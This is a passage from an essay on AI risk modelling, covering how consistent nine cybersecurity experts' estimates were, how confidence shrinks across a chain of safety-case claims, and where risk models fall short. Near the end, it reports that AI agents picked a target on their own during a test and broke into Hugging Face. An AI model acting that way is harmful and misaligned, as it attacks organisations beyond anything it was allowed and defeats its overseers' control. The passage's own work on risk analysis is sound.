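*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of expert estimates as a successful precedent. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a nuclear expert estimating a rare failure can start from thousands of reactor-years of experience with similar equipment.

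The nine cybersecurity experts had much less to start from. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts who disagreed with the group also gave wider ranges, as people who recognised their own uncertainty might. The correlation between disagreement and range width averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly did. One expert estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than the baseline without it. Another gave the same answer however difficult the task was.

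These results measure consistency, which is a weaker test than accuracy because all nine experts could agree and still be wrong. The experts also disagreed more about quantities as the tasks became harder, so their estimates were least consistent for the more capable AI that matters most for a forecast.

As described earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its simulated company network. The network was easier to attack than intended, so the institute may have misjudged its own test as well as the models. This is some evidence of how well experts predict AI progress, though a single forecast can't establish how accurate they are in general. The forecast came from people who test frontier models for a living, and it underestimated the risk.

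Informed people can also disagree widely about risk, as NASA's managers and engineers did about the Shuttle. Feynman could tell whose estimate was better by examining the reasoning behind each one. This is a good reason to ask experts to explain their numbers, though the numbers are still estimates rather than measurements.

### Confidence in a chain of claims

Barrett and colleagues, who had language models estimate confidence in parts of a safety case, also calculated how confident a developer must be in each part. They used a small fragment of an argument that a model can't assist cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, the developer's confidence in the whole is the product of its confidence in each:

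0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.70.

Being 95% sure of each of the seven components gives only 70% confidence overall, because 0.95^7 is about 0.70. To be 95% sure of the whole fragment, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues got almost the same answer by adding up the doubts, since seven doubts of 0.7% come to about 5%. A complete safety case would have many more components. With 50, each would need about 99.9% confidence.

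They caution that the result applies only to independent claims that must all be true. If the same flaw would undermine every claim, the doubts overlap, and if they overlap completely, 95% confidence in each claim is enough for 95% confidence overall. A developer could also support one claim with two separate arguments. If each is 92% likely to be sound and they are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is sound. But two arguments that rely on the same test results could easily fail together.

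Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to reach when a component depends on a judgement about the future. The experts' record above supports this view, because nobody has shown that people's estimates about AI are accurate enough to distinguish 99.3% from 95%.

Murray and colleagues accept that the same difficulty partly applies to risk models, but believe that ranges and simulation still allow confident overall claims, such as being 90% confident that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. An assessor can reach this confidence by showing that a few routes to harm are likely. But a safety claim has to set an upper limit on the damage from all routes, and simulation can't add routes that the risk model omits.

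Because probabilities are multiplied, each component added to a safety case lowers confidence that the system is safe, while each step added to a model of an attack lowers the calculated chance of harm. If an assessor splits an attack into seven steps and estimates each step's probability 10% too low, the result will be less than half the true figure.

### Whether judgement can replace data

Defenders of risk models can say that decision-makers already rely on guesses, and that a model at least makes the guesses visible. The ransomware scenario supports this argument. Readers can see that the number of teams depends on a doubtful 40% figure, and can replace it. They can also see that 200 attempts a year, at the paper's rates, would bring a team about six ransoms, half the number that the paper suggested might be needed to keep it motivated. Critics could not correct anything so specific in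 a statement that AI poses a "moderate" ransomware risk.

A risk model can also rank weak points without getting the total right. In the ransomware scenario, a defence that halved the chance of success would halve the damage, whether the total was $6 million or $600 million. The workshop paper therefore suggests comparing several models, since models that give different damage totals may still rank the same defence first. Rankings also have limits. Across Murray's nine scenarios, no single factor was consistently the main reason AI increased the damage, and a language model produced most of the estimates behind that result.

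The objection is that a detailed calculation can make invented inputs look like knowledge. The workshop participants worried that more detailed models would give a false sense of accuracy where data is poor. Giving a range for each input helps only if the experts can judge their own uncertainty, and the nine experts varied greatly in how well they could.

The missing scenarios are a more serious problem. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that had been common and removed ones that seemed unrealistic. Their method multiplies a baseline, which is zero for an attack that has never occurred, so it has no natural way to handle such attacks. They say that entirely new threats would need a different approach.

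Seven months after the nine scenarios were published, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In all nine scenarios, people choose a target and use AI to attack it, but at Hugging Face the AI agents chose the target themselves during a test, and no criminal was involved. The paper set out to study misuse, so this isn't an error in it, but anyone who treated the sum of its nine totals as the whole cyber risk from AI would have left out the year's best-known case. Early estimates for the Shuttle and for nuclear reactors also left out large parts of the risk.

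The workshop paper concludes that many current models may work as lower bounds on risk, which makes them useful for choosing between defences but much less useful for showing that a system is safe. Some of their assumptions could instead make the estimates too high. The ransomware model, for example, assumes that criminals have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't improve.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), as summarised in the workshop paper, proposes a compromise in which developers would need firm guarantees against unacceptable outcomes and would use probability estimates for the rest. This would keep expert guesses from deciding the most dangerous cases. But developers don't yet have a way to guarantee that a frontier model can't cause a particular harm, except in narrow cases, such as when software blocks a specific action.
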